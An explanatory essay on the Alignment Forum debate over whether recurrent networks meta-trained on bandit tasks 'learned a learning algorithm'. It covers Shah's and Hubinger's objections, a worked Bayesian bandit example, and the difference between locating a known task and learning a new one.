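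Some researchers doubt that the phrase "learned a learning algorithm" describes anything interesting. The argument began with *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The post described work by Wang and colleagues in which recurrent networks trained on bandits kept learning after their weights were frozen. Some readers took this as evidence that mesa-optimizers are likely and hard to avoid.

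Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the result follows from basic reinforcement learning theory. An agent that does not know which arm is best has to use its past rewards to choose well, so if training succeeds, the trained agent must adapt to those rewards. Shah was willing to call this a learning algorithm but saw no reason for it to change anyone's beliefs. He also argued that good behaviour in the training environment is almost no evidence of internal search, since the network may have memorised what good behaviour looks like. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization", agreed that the result was not new evidence about the network's internal structure.

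Another commenter suggested that, for a bandit problem, it would be enough to usually choose whichever option has given the best rewards in the last ten steps and occasionally choose at random. This rule uses memory but doesn't compare plans or fit a model.

The post's author replied that the original researchers had machine learning experience and still found the result surprising. The author also pointed to an experiment designed to distinguish a model-free learner from one that plans with an internal model, and its results favoured planning. Another reply was that trained networks do better than simple rules because they approximate Bayesian inference. On this view, the hidden state keeps the summary of past experience that an ideal agent would need. *Meta-learned models of cognition*, co-written by Botvinick and Wang, similarly argues that meta-learning can construct Bayes-optimal learning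 algorithms.

Suppose one arm paid on its first nine pulls but not on its tenth, the other arm is untried, and one pull remains. An agent that switches after every loss would try the new arm. An agent that starts by treating all payoff probabilities as equally likely would estimate a payoff probability of 0.83 for the familiar arm and 0.5 for the new one, so it would stay. Behaviour can distinguish a crude rule from a better summary of experience, but it cannot show whether the network calculates that summary by Bayesian updating, by Q-learning or in some other way.

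Shah is right about what the bandit results can show. If "learning algorithm" covers any policy that uses its history well, every capable agent with a memory has one, and we learn little from finding one. A claim that a network runs a learning algorithm is more informative if it specifies what the network stores, how each new observation changes that stored information, and on which unfamiliar tasks the same procedure should work. The TD constructions provide claims of this kind, which researchers can test.

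The distinction also matters for safety. One participant distinguished locating a task the system already knows how to do from learning a new one. If a safety argument depends on a system lacking some capability, learning is the greater concern because the system could acquire that capability after the tests. The same participant warned that the boundary is blurred, and that a system that can only locate tasks may still surprise its developers if they misjudge how broadly its knowledge applies. The boundary is measurable in the regression experiments, where a network trained on 64 tasks locates a known task and one trained on 32,768 learns a new one. Nobody has a comparable count of the tasks in a language model's training text.
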